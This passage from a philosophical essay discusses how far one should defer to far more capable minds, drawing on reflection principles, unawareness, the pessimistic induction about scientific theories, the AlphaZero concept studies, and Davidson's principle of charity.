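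The same argument also works when your future self is obviously not worth trusting. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses David Christensen's example of a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you know that you will take it tonight. If you now think there is a 1% chance that you can fly, you will sell a ticket that pays $1 if you can fly for a cent today and buy it back for 99 cents tomorrow. You will certainly lose money, but it would be silly to avoid the loss by believing today that you can fly. Briggs concludes that a guaranteed loss of this sort shows self-doubt, the suspicion that your own beliefs are incoherent, and that you can have this suspicion without being incoherent.

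The betting argument is even weaker when the better mind is somebody else. A trader could make money by buying tickets from the mind at 60 cents and selling them to you at 90, but neither you nor the mind would be certain to lose. The argument therefore can't show that you should treat the mind as an expert.

Expected impairment is the best-known exception to Reflection. Elga gives the example of Bob, who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive perfectly well. Van Fraassen (1995) says that his critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would drive him mad.

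Another exception is lost information. Joe had sushi this morning and expects to have forgotten it in a year, but he shouldn't start doubting it now. Elga's solution is for Joe to treat his future self as a guru, by asking what that self would think if it also had this morning's memories.

People can also lose information by losing track of time. Suppose you are waiting for a train and have no watch. You think there is a 50% chance that the train will come, and you know that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour has already passed, and your credence that the train will come will have dropped to, say, 40%. Knowing this in advance is no reason to lower your credence to 40% now. Elga therefore adds that you should ask what your future self would believe if it knew the time.

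Elga thinks experts and gurus are rare even when nobody is drunk or forgetful. If your forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude she was crazy, so you were prepared to follow her only within a certain range. And even if an adviser were perfect, you couldn't be completely sure you had identified her correctly.

Briggs allows for such doubts by subtracting the error you expect from the credence you expect. Suppose your friend Persi, a magician, will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he says "heads", there is a 90% chance that he knew, a 5% chance that he guessed right and a 5% chance that he guessed wrong. So your credence in heads now, on the supposition that you will become certain of it, should be 1 − 0.05, or 0.95.

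The woman can treat her forecast the same way. Suppose she thinks that if the mind rejected her belief, there would be a 20% chance that something had gone wrong with the mind, making its opinion worthless. In that case, her own evidence would still support a credence of 0.90. Her credence given rejection is therefore 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.19 instead of 0.01. If she trusts the mind completely when it agrees with her, a 40% forecast of rejection now lowers her credence to about 0.67 instead of 0.60. She should be able to explain why she doubts the mind only when it disagrees with her, as you can with the eggplants.

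### The scientist who expects to change her mind

Briggs also discusses a supposed exception that is closer to the woman's situation. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. The case can seem like an exception because expecting to find evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it, which suggests that she need not be less confident yet.

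Briggs says that a scientist who expects to lose confidence in her hypothesis should lower her confidence now, as long as she expects the new evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it well. This follows from the averaging rule. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her credence will end up at 0.01 and a 20% chance that it will end up at 0.99. Her credence today should be about 0.21. She doesn't yet know what is wrong with her hypothesis, but she knows what usually happens to such discoveries, and that is evidence too. Briggs allows that the scientist may have practical reasons to be more confident than this, if scientists need confidence to succeed.

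It is harder to say what she should do if she expects her standards to change. In another of Briggs's examples, you don't know whether God exists, and you are thinking of doing a PhD at a university where all the professors think people can choose what to believe. You are 90% sure you would come to believe in God there. You should ignore that forecast if you think the university would corrupt your standards, but it should affect your credence today if you think you would learn to notice a kind of evidence you now miss. The university could also do some of both.

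Spohn lets the person herself judge which of two states of mind is superior. He thinks every change must be for the better or for the worse, because truth is the only standard. Some changes look mixed, as when you learn that you have a date with the president next Friday and at the same moment forget that you had agreed to meet the vice president then. Spohn treats this as two changes, one good and one bad. But he has no general rule for someone who first forgets some things and then learns others. He suggests that you would have to work out what you would have believed if you had learned the new things without forgetting the old ones.

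### When the mind has no opinion to match

The averaging rule works only if the mind has a credence in your claim. A botanist, for example, probably has no credence at all in the claim that an oak has a stronger vegetative soul than a fern. A very low credence would be misleading if it suggested that the fern might have the stronger soul.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the mind would end up at 0.99 about fish, a 10% chance that it would end up at 0.01, and a 40% chance that it would no longer think in terms of consciousness. Her credence should be

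0.5 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.4 × c

where c is her credence that fish are conscious on the supposition that the mind has dropped the concept. The expert rule gives her no value for c, because there is no P′(H) to put there. If c is 0, her credence should be about 0.50, and if c is 1, it should be about 0.90. She could set those cases aside and average over the rest, which gives about 0.83. But that is her credence on the assumption that the mind would keep the concept, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't.

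### Possibilities you haven't thought of

She also has to allow for concepts that the mind has and she lacks. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who made the decision hadn't considered climate change at all, so they hadn't given it even a low probability. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use this as an example of unawareness.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Suppose you are deciding whether to go on renting your flat or buy one, and you have considered only whether your rent will go up. If you then realise that your landlord might sell the flat, you add a new possibility to your list, which they call expansion. If you realise that interest rates might rise, you can split the possibilities already on your list by whether rates rise, which they call refinement.

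You can prepare for expansion by adding "none of the above" to the list and giving it some credence. When you discover a new possibility, you give it a share of that credence. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense if "none of the above" is supposed to cover every other way the world might be. To understand it, you would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including some you can't describe. Chloé de Canson and others think a rational person should always leave room for possibilities she has missed.

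Even if the hypothesis makes sense, it is hard to use. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 20% chance that the true theory of the mind is one nobody has thought of. She can't work out from that theory how likely it is that fish are conscious, because she doesn't know what the theory is. She also can't easily use Bayes's rule to test the hypothesis, because she doesn't know what evidence to expect if it is true.

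Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest version for people who have reason to think they have left something out. For example, even supporters of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight admit that nobody can predict all the consequences. They can sensibly give some credence to "a side effect we haven't thought of", which covers many possibilities but not all of them.

### Do new possibilities leave the old ones in proportion?

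Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has flu (0.6), a cold (0.3) or an allergy (0.1). She then hears about a disease she had never heard of, and gives it a credence of 0.2. The other three must now share the remaining 0.8. Under the rule that Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed, she should keep them in proportion. For any two incompatible claims A and B that she had already considered and given some credence,

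P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P⁺ stands for her credences after her awareness has grown. Flu falls to 0.48, a cold to 0.24 and an allergy to 0.08, so flu is still twice as likely as a cold.

If this were always right, you could predict part of the effect of ideas you have never heard of. Learning them might lower your credence in your present hypotheses, but it would never make one of those hypotheses more likely relative to another.

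Steele and Stefánsson show that new ideas can change how likely you think one existing claim is relative to another. Before Einstein, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Suppose one of them has a credence of 0.9 that it does and 0.1 that it doesn't. He then hears about special relativity, which implies that it doesn't, and gives the theory a credence of 0.3. If he divides the remaining 0.7 in the old proportions, he ends up with 0.63 for "it does" and 0.07 + 0.3, or 0.37, for "it doesn't". He used to think the first claim was nine times as likely as the second and now thinks it is less than twice as likely, though he has done nothing unreasonable.

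A defender could reply that the claims about light no longer mean the same thing once someone has heard of relativity, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Steele and Stefánsson think this reply is ad hoc and makes the rule much less interesting. A better response is to weaken the rule. The physicist's credences do stay in proportion on the supposition that one of the old theories is true, and perhaps the rule should require only that.

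Steele and Stefánsson's last example is a problem for the weaker rule too. You are thinking of going to a film, which may be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then it occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect it to be easy. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you now think a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before. You have only split each old possibility in two, without adding a competing theory, yet the relative probabilities of the old possibilities have changed. Someone might object that you had overlooked evidence you already had, but you didn't see that it mattered until you thought of the new distinction.

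So the woman can't work out in advance how better concepts would change her credence that fish are conscious, even if she is sure that better concepts are coming. Steele and Stefánsson's model also covers only people who gain possibilities. They mention someone who used to believe in homeopathy, learns that it has only psychological effects, and stops counting it among the possible physical treatments for an illness. They think this may also be rational learning, but leave it for future work.

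## What does the history of inquiry suggest they would reject?

We know more than people in 1850 did, and we have rejected some of what they believed. If we count how often beliefs of a certain kind have survived, we can forecast how similar beliefs of ours would fare with minds that know more than we do. Tolstoy made such a forecast in 1893, when he wrote that unless his century was an exception, later generations would think of some of its science as his own thought of medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet replied to such pessimists in 1895 by pointing to scientific progress. In 1823 two scientists had called it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, and forty years later others had isolated and analysed haemoglobin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* treats this quarrel as the start of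 a debate that continues today.

Tolstoy and Richet looked at different parts of the same history. Philosophers have since argued more carefully, but they still disagree about which part to count.

### Theories that worked and were wrong

The best-known modern forecast comes from an attack on scientific realism, the view that our successful theories are roughly true and that the things they describe exist. Realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replies by listing theories that succeeded in their day although, as far as we can tell, some of their central terms referred to nothing. The list includes theories of the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of ancient medicine, the caloric fluid that chemists once identified with heat, and the vital forces of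 early physiology. It also includes the phlogiston theory, though philosophers dispute what "phlogiston" referred to.

Laudan's best example is the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light as air carries sound. Fresnel's ether theory made a very surprising prediction, that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc. When people looked, they found it. The physicist Maxwell remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists now explain the spot without an ether.

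Laudan guesses that for every highly successful past theory that we still think described real things, one could find half a dozen that did not. If he is right, about 86% of successful past theories did not describe real things. The pessimistic induction is the inference from this record that most of our own successful theories will probably turn out not to either.

The 86% is a guess, and nobody has agreed on how to count theories. The Encyclopedia article also points out that the evidence for modern medicine is far better than the evidence for the humours was, so it would be odd to expect the same failure rate from both. Later writers have found examples that are harder to dismiss. Peter Vickers's list includes Bohr's correct prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium, which Bohr derived from a model of the atom that physicists have since replaced.

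Some philosophers think Laudan wanted only to break the link between success and truth, not to make a forecast. If they are right, a believer can't use his list to estimate how likely her beliefs are to be rejected. The list still weakens one of her reasons for holding them, because she can't treat a theory's success as strong evidence that the theory is close to the truth.

Scientists have also mistakenly rejected theories. Laudan notes that most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned the atomic theory because it was so unsuccessful, and that Wegener's theory of moving continents failed for about thirty years before a modified version became orthodox. More capable minds might therefore accept some claims that we have rejected.

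### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2006) argues that the greatest threat to realism is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good alternatives to their theories. To explain why children resemble their parents, Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and grow into the matching parts of the child. On this theory, the parent's features help to cause the child's. Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, as two cakes are alike when they are made from the same recipe.

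Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but they will settle on a false theory if they never considered the true one. The biologist August Weismann, for example, wrongly thought that the hereditary material must break up into its components as an embryo develops, because he could think of no other way for cells to become different. Stanford concludes that present scientists are probably missing alternatives too, and that we should not believe theories that depend on this kind of reasoning.

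Laudan's argument is weakened by the objection that our theories have much more evidence behind them than the theory of humours did. This argument can survive that objection, because it is less obvious that we are better than Darwin at imagining what nobody has imagined yet. It also applies directly to minds that have more concepts than we do. The woman who believes that fish are conscious had no way to decide how much credence to give "none of the above". If she knew how often the theory that was eventually accepted had been missing from everybody's list, she could use that frequency as a starting point.

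She can't get that figure from Stanford's cases. His main examples are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity, a small sample from one subject. Darwin himself called his theory a "provisional hypothesis", so its failure is weak evidence about theories that scientists regard as settled. In some other cases, people had thought of roughly the right alternative long before they could show that it was right. People speculated about atoms for some 2,000 years before anybody had a successful atomic theory, and there were many unsuccessful wave theories of light before the 1820s.

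### The objections philosophers missed

Mizrahi, in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, applies Stanford's reasoning to philosophy. Bertrand Russell argued that a proper name stands for a description, and Saul Kripke later raised objections that many philosophers consider serious. A. J. Ayer defended the principle that a factual statement has meaning only if experience could count for or against it, and Alonzo Church found a serious problem with Ayer's second version of the principle. According to legend, most philosophers assumed that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963. Mizrahi gives eight such examples and concludes that our present philosophical theories probably face serious objections that nobody has thought of. He infers that we should probably not believe these theories.

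Ballantyne's argument about people who never became philosophers needed this sort of record, but Mizrahi didn't collect it fairly. He picked theories to which somebody had found a serious objection, much as Nina picked coins that had landed on the negation. A better sample would include theories that philosophers attacked for decades without finding anything new. Even a serious objection may not refute a theory, since a small change to the theory may answer it.

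The conclusion is more plausible for detailed theories than for simple claims. Russell's theory of names is one of many possible theories, so someone can sensibly think that some other theory is probably right. But philosophers defend both "fish are conscious" and "fish are not conscious", and the history of missed objections can't make both improbable. At most, it should make people on each side less confident.

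Mizrahi also argues that answering objections does nothing to support a theory. Imagine an urn with one red ball and 100 blue ones. If you take out a blue ball and somebody replaces it with another, you are no more likely to draw the red ball next time. He thinks objections are like the blue balls, because there is always another that nobody has thought of.

This seems too strong. Suppose your credence in a theory is 0.5, and you think critics would have a 50% chance of refuting it each decade if it were false and no chance if it were true. After one decade without a refutation, your credence should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, and after two it should be 0.8. Mizrahi's history is a good reason to think that critics work more slowly than this, so each decade a theory survives should raise your credence by less. Survival would not raise it at all only if critics were no more likely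 to refute false theories than true ones.

### What the new theories kept

Poincaré pointed out in 1900 that Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappear in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism with a different interpretation. Structural realists conclude that we should believe a successful theory's claims about the relations between things, but not its claims about their nature. Other selective realists, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, think we should believe the parts of a theory that produced its successes, and they expect later theories to keep those parts.

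Einstein's treatment of Newton fits this well. Newton's theory of gravity explained 531 arc-seconds per century of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree), but not all of it. Einstein made sure his theory gave Newton's law as an approximation, and explained the rest of the shift by the curvature of space and time.

If we could identify the right parts in advance, we could use this to forecast which of our beliefs would survive. Stanford objects that philosophers use present theories to decide both what an old theory got right and what made it successful, so it's no surprise that the two match. Psillos replies that we can work out what made a theory successful without looking at its successor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Einstein as an example. But if somebody had asked Maxwell which parts of the theory of light were safest, he might well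 have included the ether, which physicists later abandoned.

Vickers offers a more cautious rule. If a hypothesis implies a weaker claim that would have been enough to make a successful prediction, the success gives us no reason to believe anything more than the weaker claim. Suppose the woman concludes that fish consciously feel pain from the fact that injured fish stop eating and start again when given a painkiller. She could explain this with the weaker claim that injury puts fish into some internal state that changes their behaviour and that painkillers relieve. This claim is at least as likely to survive as her original one, which implies it. But it leaves open whether fish are conscious, which is what she wanted to know.

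### Most science is recent

Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that Laudan's examples are too old. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for about three centuries. If it doubles every d years, then the share of all articles that appeared in the last n × d years is

1 − 1/2ⁿ

If the total number of scientific articles doubles every 20 years, 75% of them appeared in the last 40 years. Fahrbach estimates that at least 95% of all scientific work done up to 2010 came after 1915, and at least 80% came after 1950.

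Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than 100 years ago, so those failures all come from roughly the first 5% of scientific work. Fahrbach thinks our best theories have been almost completely stable since then. His examples include evolution, the claim that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, and the claim that there are billions of galaxies. He doubts anyone could find more than one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted in the last 50 to 80 years and later abandoned.

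Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls this a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege. He has also argued that earlier scientists could have said the same thing. If scientific work grows exponentially, the share done in the previous 40 years is the same at any date. With a doubling time of 20 years, a physicist in 1890 could have said that 75% of all scientific work had been done since 1850, and that the ether theory had survived that work.

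In a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues that today's best theories have had far more predictive success than any theory that scientists have refuted. If so, we are in a better position than the physicist of 1890. But we would need to identify the best theories without relying on which ones survived, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed theory was never one of the best.

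The argument is also less reassuring when the judges are Carlsmith's ten million minds. If the number of articles kept doubling every 20 years for another century, everything published so far would be about 3% of the total. A theory that has survived a twentyfold increase in scientific work has been tested seriously, but these minds could test it for another 1,000 years.

### How rare are true theories?

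Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that the induction fails even if Laudan is right about the history. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true, and that 95% of the true theories are successful but only 5% of the false ones are. Then 95 true theories and 45 false ones are successful, so 68% of the successful theories are true.

Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 theories are true. This time 19 true theories and 49 false ones are successful, so only 28% of the successful theories are true. Success is just as good a test as before, but there were fewer true theories for it to find. In general, if a proportion b of all the theories are true,

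P(true | successful) = 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b))

Laudan's ratio of six successful theories later rejected for every one that survived would arise if about 9 theories in 1,000 were true. So a long list of successful theories that turned out to be false could mean that true theories used to be rare, rather than that success is a poor guide to truth. True theories may be more common among those that scientists consider today.

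Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, turn the same objection against realists. Someone who argues that a theory is probably true because it is successful also needs to know what proportion of the candidate theories were true, which statisticians call the base rate. Magnus and Callender think nobody can find this out. They ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that people understood it differently at different times. They prefer what they call retail arguments, such as those about whether atoms or neutrinos exist, over wholesale arguments about all of science.

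Neither side has accepted the charge. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defends the pessimistic induction against Lewis by appealing to its original aim. On the realist side, Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the objection assumes somebody picks theories at random from a population, which realists don't do. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) makes the related point that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general.

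The objection defends success as a test more than it defends any particular belief. In the first example, 45 of the 140 successful theories are false. Someone who believes one of the 140, and knows nothing else about it, should therefore think there is a 32% chance it is false. The chance is the same whether the test is poor or true theories are rare. She can expect better odds only if she has reason to think the theories scientists now consider are more often true than those they considered in the past.

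### Choosing the record

The answer depends heavily on the reference class, the group of beliefs we count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mizrahi collected 124 theories and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15%, and were debating 12%. Sampling at random avoids choosing theories because they failed, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted theories will last.

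For medicine, Fahrbach cites a review of 49 clinical studies that had each been cited more than 1,000 times and had reported that a treatment worked. Later studies that were at least as large and as well controlled contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects than another 16% had reported. One of the failed claims was that hormone pills protect menopausal women from heart disease.

| What we count | How much of it failed |
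|---|---|
| Successful past theories, on Laudan's guess | About 86% |
| Past theories of what the world is fundamentally made of | Nearly all |
| 40 theories picked at random | 15% abandoned, 12% in dispute |
| 49 highly cited clinical studies | 16% contradicted, 16% weakened |
| The most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years | Almost none, on Fahrbach's account |

General relativity belongs to several of these classes. It is successful, it is fundamental, and it has survived since 1915, a period in which about 95% of all scientific work was done. Depending on which class we use, we might be almost certain that more capable minds would reject it or almost certain that they wouldn't. To choose between the classes, we need to know which features of a theory affect its chances of survival.

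For fundamental theories, we have evidence that doesn't depend on counting. Magnus and Callender point out that the geometry of space and time can change in general relativity but not in quantum theory, so the two theories can't both be completely right. We can reasonably expect far more capable minds to replace at least one of them, while keeping many of its equations as approximations. But Magnus and Callender warn that it is unclear which theories count as fundamental, because physicists' views on this have changed.

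Everyday observations look much safer. When Hilary Putnam described the pessimistic induction, he suggested that words for things we can observe might be an exception. Scientists have changed their theories of matter many times, but each new theory still had to allow for rocks that people can throw. More capable minds might explain a rock very differently without denying that there is one on the path.

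Well-tested scientific claims come next, provided they aren't about what everything is made of. It is hard to see how anyone could discover that bacteria and viruses don't cause infectious diseases, though more capable minds would surely add a great deal about how they cause them. The finding of a single clinical study is much less secure, even if the study is famous.

Philosophy probably has the worst prospects, but we also have the least idea how to measure them. Philosophical theories have no successful predictions like Fresnel's bright spot to show that they work, and people still defend many theories that others think they have refuted.

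The claim that fish are conscious is partly biological and partly philosophical. The woman has good reason to think that better minds would accept most of what she knows about the nerves and behaviour of fish, but much less reason to think they would accept her view about what makes an animal conscious. If she used Laudan's figure of 86% as the chance of rejection, and expected the mind's credence to be either 0.99 or 0.01, her own credence would fall to about 0.15. With a figure of 15%, it would be about 0.84. She should give more weight to the records of beliefs with similar support than to records that merely include hers.

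### Where stronger players already exist

In chess, we can compare our concepts with those of a much stronger player. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether the program had picked up human concepts such as king safety and material advantage. At different stages of training, they checked whether a simple formula could predict a position's score on each concept from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. By the end, they could predict the scores well for many of the concepts. This suggests that a much stronger player can arrive at many of our concepts independently, though it doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves.

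Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They searched the network for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse ones, and kept those that seemed new compared with human games and that they could teach to another network. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and tried a new set. All four improved, but the study had only four players and no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Neither study measured how many human concepts AlphaZero would reject, and the second selected only teachable concepts. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so we can check that AlphaZero plays better than we do, but we couldn't use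 a similar contest to check who understands consciousness better.

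## Could such a mind find nearly everything we believe false?

The history of inquiry suggests that far more capable minds would reject some of our beliefs. A further worry is that they would reject nearly all of them, including our beliefs about rocks and rain. Descartes said he didn't care if an angel thought our clearest perceptions were false. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and argued that no angel could find most of our beliefs false, because it could not work out what we believe without finding us right about most things.

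### Making sense of a stranger

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an example from sailing. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide he uses the word differently.

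In radical interpretation, you have to work out what a speaker means and believes without knowing anything about either beforehand. You can observe which sentences she accepts as true and when, but this depends on both what she means by them and what she believes. In an example from Thorpe's *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error* (2017), the presence of a cat usually causes a speaker to accept "lá se vai um gato". You guess that the sentence means there is a cat around, and that she believes there is. Your guess relies on her usually being right about cats, because if she could be wrong nearly every time, the sentence might mean anything.

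After many such guesses, you can work out what individual words mean and use them to interpret sentences about things you can't both see. You also prefer interpretations that make her beliefs fit together, so you may decide that she sometimes mistakes a small dog for a cat. But you can't decide that she is wrong about most of what she sees, because your translation depends on the assumption that she is mostly right. Following the principle of charity means interpreting people as being right on most matters, as far as you can judge, while allowing for mistakes you can explain. Davidson thinks we have to follow it to understand anyone.

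The principle also covers beliefs that go beyond what people can see. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, considers someone who sees a cloud pass in front of the sun but has no idea what either really is. He may have superstitions about both, but he still knows that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, and that he can't hit either with a stone. If he denied all this and also that clouds appear in the sky, we would have little reason to think his belief was about clouds. Reynolds adds that nobody has a good way to count beliefs, so "most" can only mean broad agreement on many important topics.

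### An interpreter who knows everything

Charity seems to guarantee only that the interpreter and the speaker agree, and they could both be wrong. Davidson seemed to answer this worry by imagining an interpreter who can't be wrong:

1. Imagine an interpreter who knows everything about the world, and knows what would cause you to accept any sentence.
2. This interpreter works out your beliefs in the same way as any other interpreter.
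3. So it must find you right about most things, by its own standards.
4. Its standards are correct, because it knows everything.
5. So you are right about most things.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton object that the interpreter is only imaginary. On their reading, the argument shows that if there were such an interpreter, it would think most of your beliefs were true. But a world that contained one might be very different from ours. Suppose a scientist is keeping your brain in a vat and feeding it false experiences. Perhaps an all-knowing being would have rescued you, so that in the most similar world containing one, you have a body and your beliefs are true. Your beliefs in the vat could still be mostly false.

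Reynolds restates the argument to avoid this. He compares any world that has a believer in it with a second world that is identical except for whatever the interpreter needs in order to be there. If you are in a vat in the first world, you are still in one in the second. The interpreter in the second world discovers your beliefs and must agree with most of them, so most of them are true. Your surroundings, brain and behaviour are the same in both worlds, so your beliefs should be the same too, and most of them must also be true in the first.

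Even a brain in a vat might have mostly true beliefs, because it may not believe what we believe. A computer causes all its experiences, so its thought "there is a cat" may be about whatever in the computer usually produces that thought. As Thorpe points out, Davidson's argument allows that you might be a brain in a vat, as long as you have mostly true beliefs or none at all.

### Does understanding require agreement?

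Reynolds's version still assumes that an interpreter must agree with most of a speaker's beliefs. *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument* (Ward 1989) discusses two philosophers who doubt this. Jonathan Bennett finds it implausible that anyone who understands you must share most of your beliefs. He also thinks that an interpreter with mostly false beliefs could understand a speaker with the same false beliefs. Colin McGinn argues that a belief may get its content from the beliefs around it even if none of them is true. Ward agrees that Davidson's usual reply to McGinn's argument fails, but thinks Davidson can still defend his conclusion by appealing to an all-knowing interpreter.

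Imagining an all-knowing interpreter can't by itself show that most of your beliefs are true, because critics can equally imagine an interpreter who is wrong about everything. If this interpreter must also share most of your beliefs, then most of your beliefs are false. To choose the all-knowing interpreter over the mistaken one, you would already need to know that people can't be wrong about nearly everything. Thorpe accepts this objection, and Davidson himself came to regret using the all-knowing interpreter. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, quotes him as saying that anything he could show with the interpreter, he could show better without it.

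Thorpe thinks Davidson already had a better argument. An interpreter has to explain why the speaker says what she says in her actual surroundings. Someone who wrongly thinks that dogs cause her to say "lá se vai um gato" is explaining something that never happened. A correct interpretation must match her simplest sentences with what usually causes her to accept them, so most of those sentences will be true when she accepts them.

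This version depends on a theory about what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another. Carlsmith's minds could scan her brain, and perhaps they could tell from its state that she believes there is a cat, whatever caused the belief. Reynolds tests this with a story about aliens who raise exact copies of human beings in empty space. Machines stimulate each copy's body just as the world stimulates the original on Earth. One woman goes through the motions of putting on make-up and driving to work, with no make-up or car. Judging by her brain, experiences and movements, she seems to be wrong about nearly everything.

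Reynolds denies this. He imagines being told what will happen and then visiting the void for five minutes. It would seem to him that he was standing in a rainy street, and he might move as if he were, but he wouldn't believe it was raining. He concludes that experiences and movements don't settle what someone believes. That seems right for the visitor, who remembers real rain and knows about the machines. It is less clear that a woman who has spent her life in the void has true beliefs about machines rather than false beliefs about cars.

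Sosa questions the causal theory more directly. People usually learn to recognise fires by encountering them, but someone could in principle be born with the same ability. She might then have beliefs about fires that no fire had caused. If so, she could have beliefs about the world without the causal history that was supposed to make most of them true.

### What the argument protects

The philosopher Barry Stroud, whom Sosa discusses, separates two claims in Davidson's work. The stronger is that nobody's beliefs could be nearly all false. The weaker is that nobody could correctly interpret a person while thinking that nearly all her beliefs were false. Stroud thinks the requirements of interpretation support only the weaker claim.

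The weaker claim is enough to answer someone who fears that a more capable mind would find nearly all her beliefs false. The mind has to understand her beliefs before it can reject them, and it can't understand them while thinking nearly all of them are false. But Sosa rightly says that this doesn't show her beliefs are true. The mind might fail to understand her or might share her mistakes.

Even the stronger claim allows a lot of error. Davidson accepts that any particular belief, or set of beliefs, about the world around us may be false. Sosa imagines that controllers took over a man's brain while the man slept. His words still have the meanings they got from years of ordinary life, so when he thinks the next morning that he is standing in his kitchen, he is wrong. Sosa also points out that an argument that gave every belief some support merely because somebody held it would support astrologers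 as well as astronomers.

The beliefs best protected against being found false are those about things people can see and touch, and the simple background beliefs that go with them. Reynolds mentions the philosopher George Berkeley, who thought matter didn't exist but didn't conclude that people were wrong about whether they were eating dinner. A more capable mind could likewise replace all our fundamental theories and still agree that we had dinner.

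To understand the woman's word "fish", such a mind would have to agree with most of her everyday beliefs about fish, such as that they swim, have fins and live in water. It wouldn't have to agree that fish are conscious. It could also reject all her other philosophical beliefs, because they are a small part of what she believes.

### Concepts with nothing in common with ours

A far more capable mind might also think in concepts that have nothing in common with ours. Philosophers call a whole system of concepts a conceptual scheme. Davidson treats two languages as expressing the same scheme if we can translate one into the other, so a wholly alien scheme would be expressed in a language we couldn't translate at all. He thinks we can't make sense of the idea of such a language.

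He begins by asking what would make such a thing a language. One answer is that it organises the world. You organise a closet by arranging the things in it, and if someone told you to organise the closet but leave the shirts and shoes alone, you wouldn't know what to do. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in it. If we can pick out those things too, we can translate some of the language.

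Another answer is that the language fits all the evidence there could ever be. Davidson thinks this just means that what its speakers say is true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but impossible to translate. But he thinks we don't understand truth in another language apart from translation. For example, we can explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, which requires translating it.

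Perhaps we could identify an alien scheme through intermediaries. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we should wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

He also considers languages that we can translate only in part. We can make sense of local failures of translation because we understand everything around them. But when people reject a sentence that we accept, nothing forces us to say that they have different concepts rather than different beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of many schemes, we can't make sense of there being only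 one.

Our inability to recognise something doesn't show that it couldn't exist. *Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) criticises this part of the case, which it calls the argument from verifiability. McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, describes a view on which minds can differ as much as bodies do, and aliens could have concepts that don't overlap with ours and that we couldn't understand. *Schemes and Rudiments* argues that Davidson's claim about translation conflicts with how people acquire languages and how languages evolve. An adult can say many things that she couldn't have translated into the language she spoke at three.

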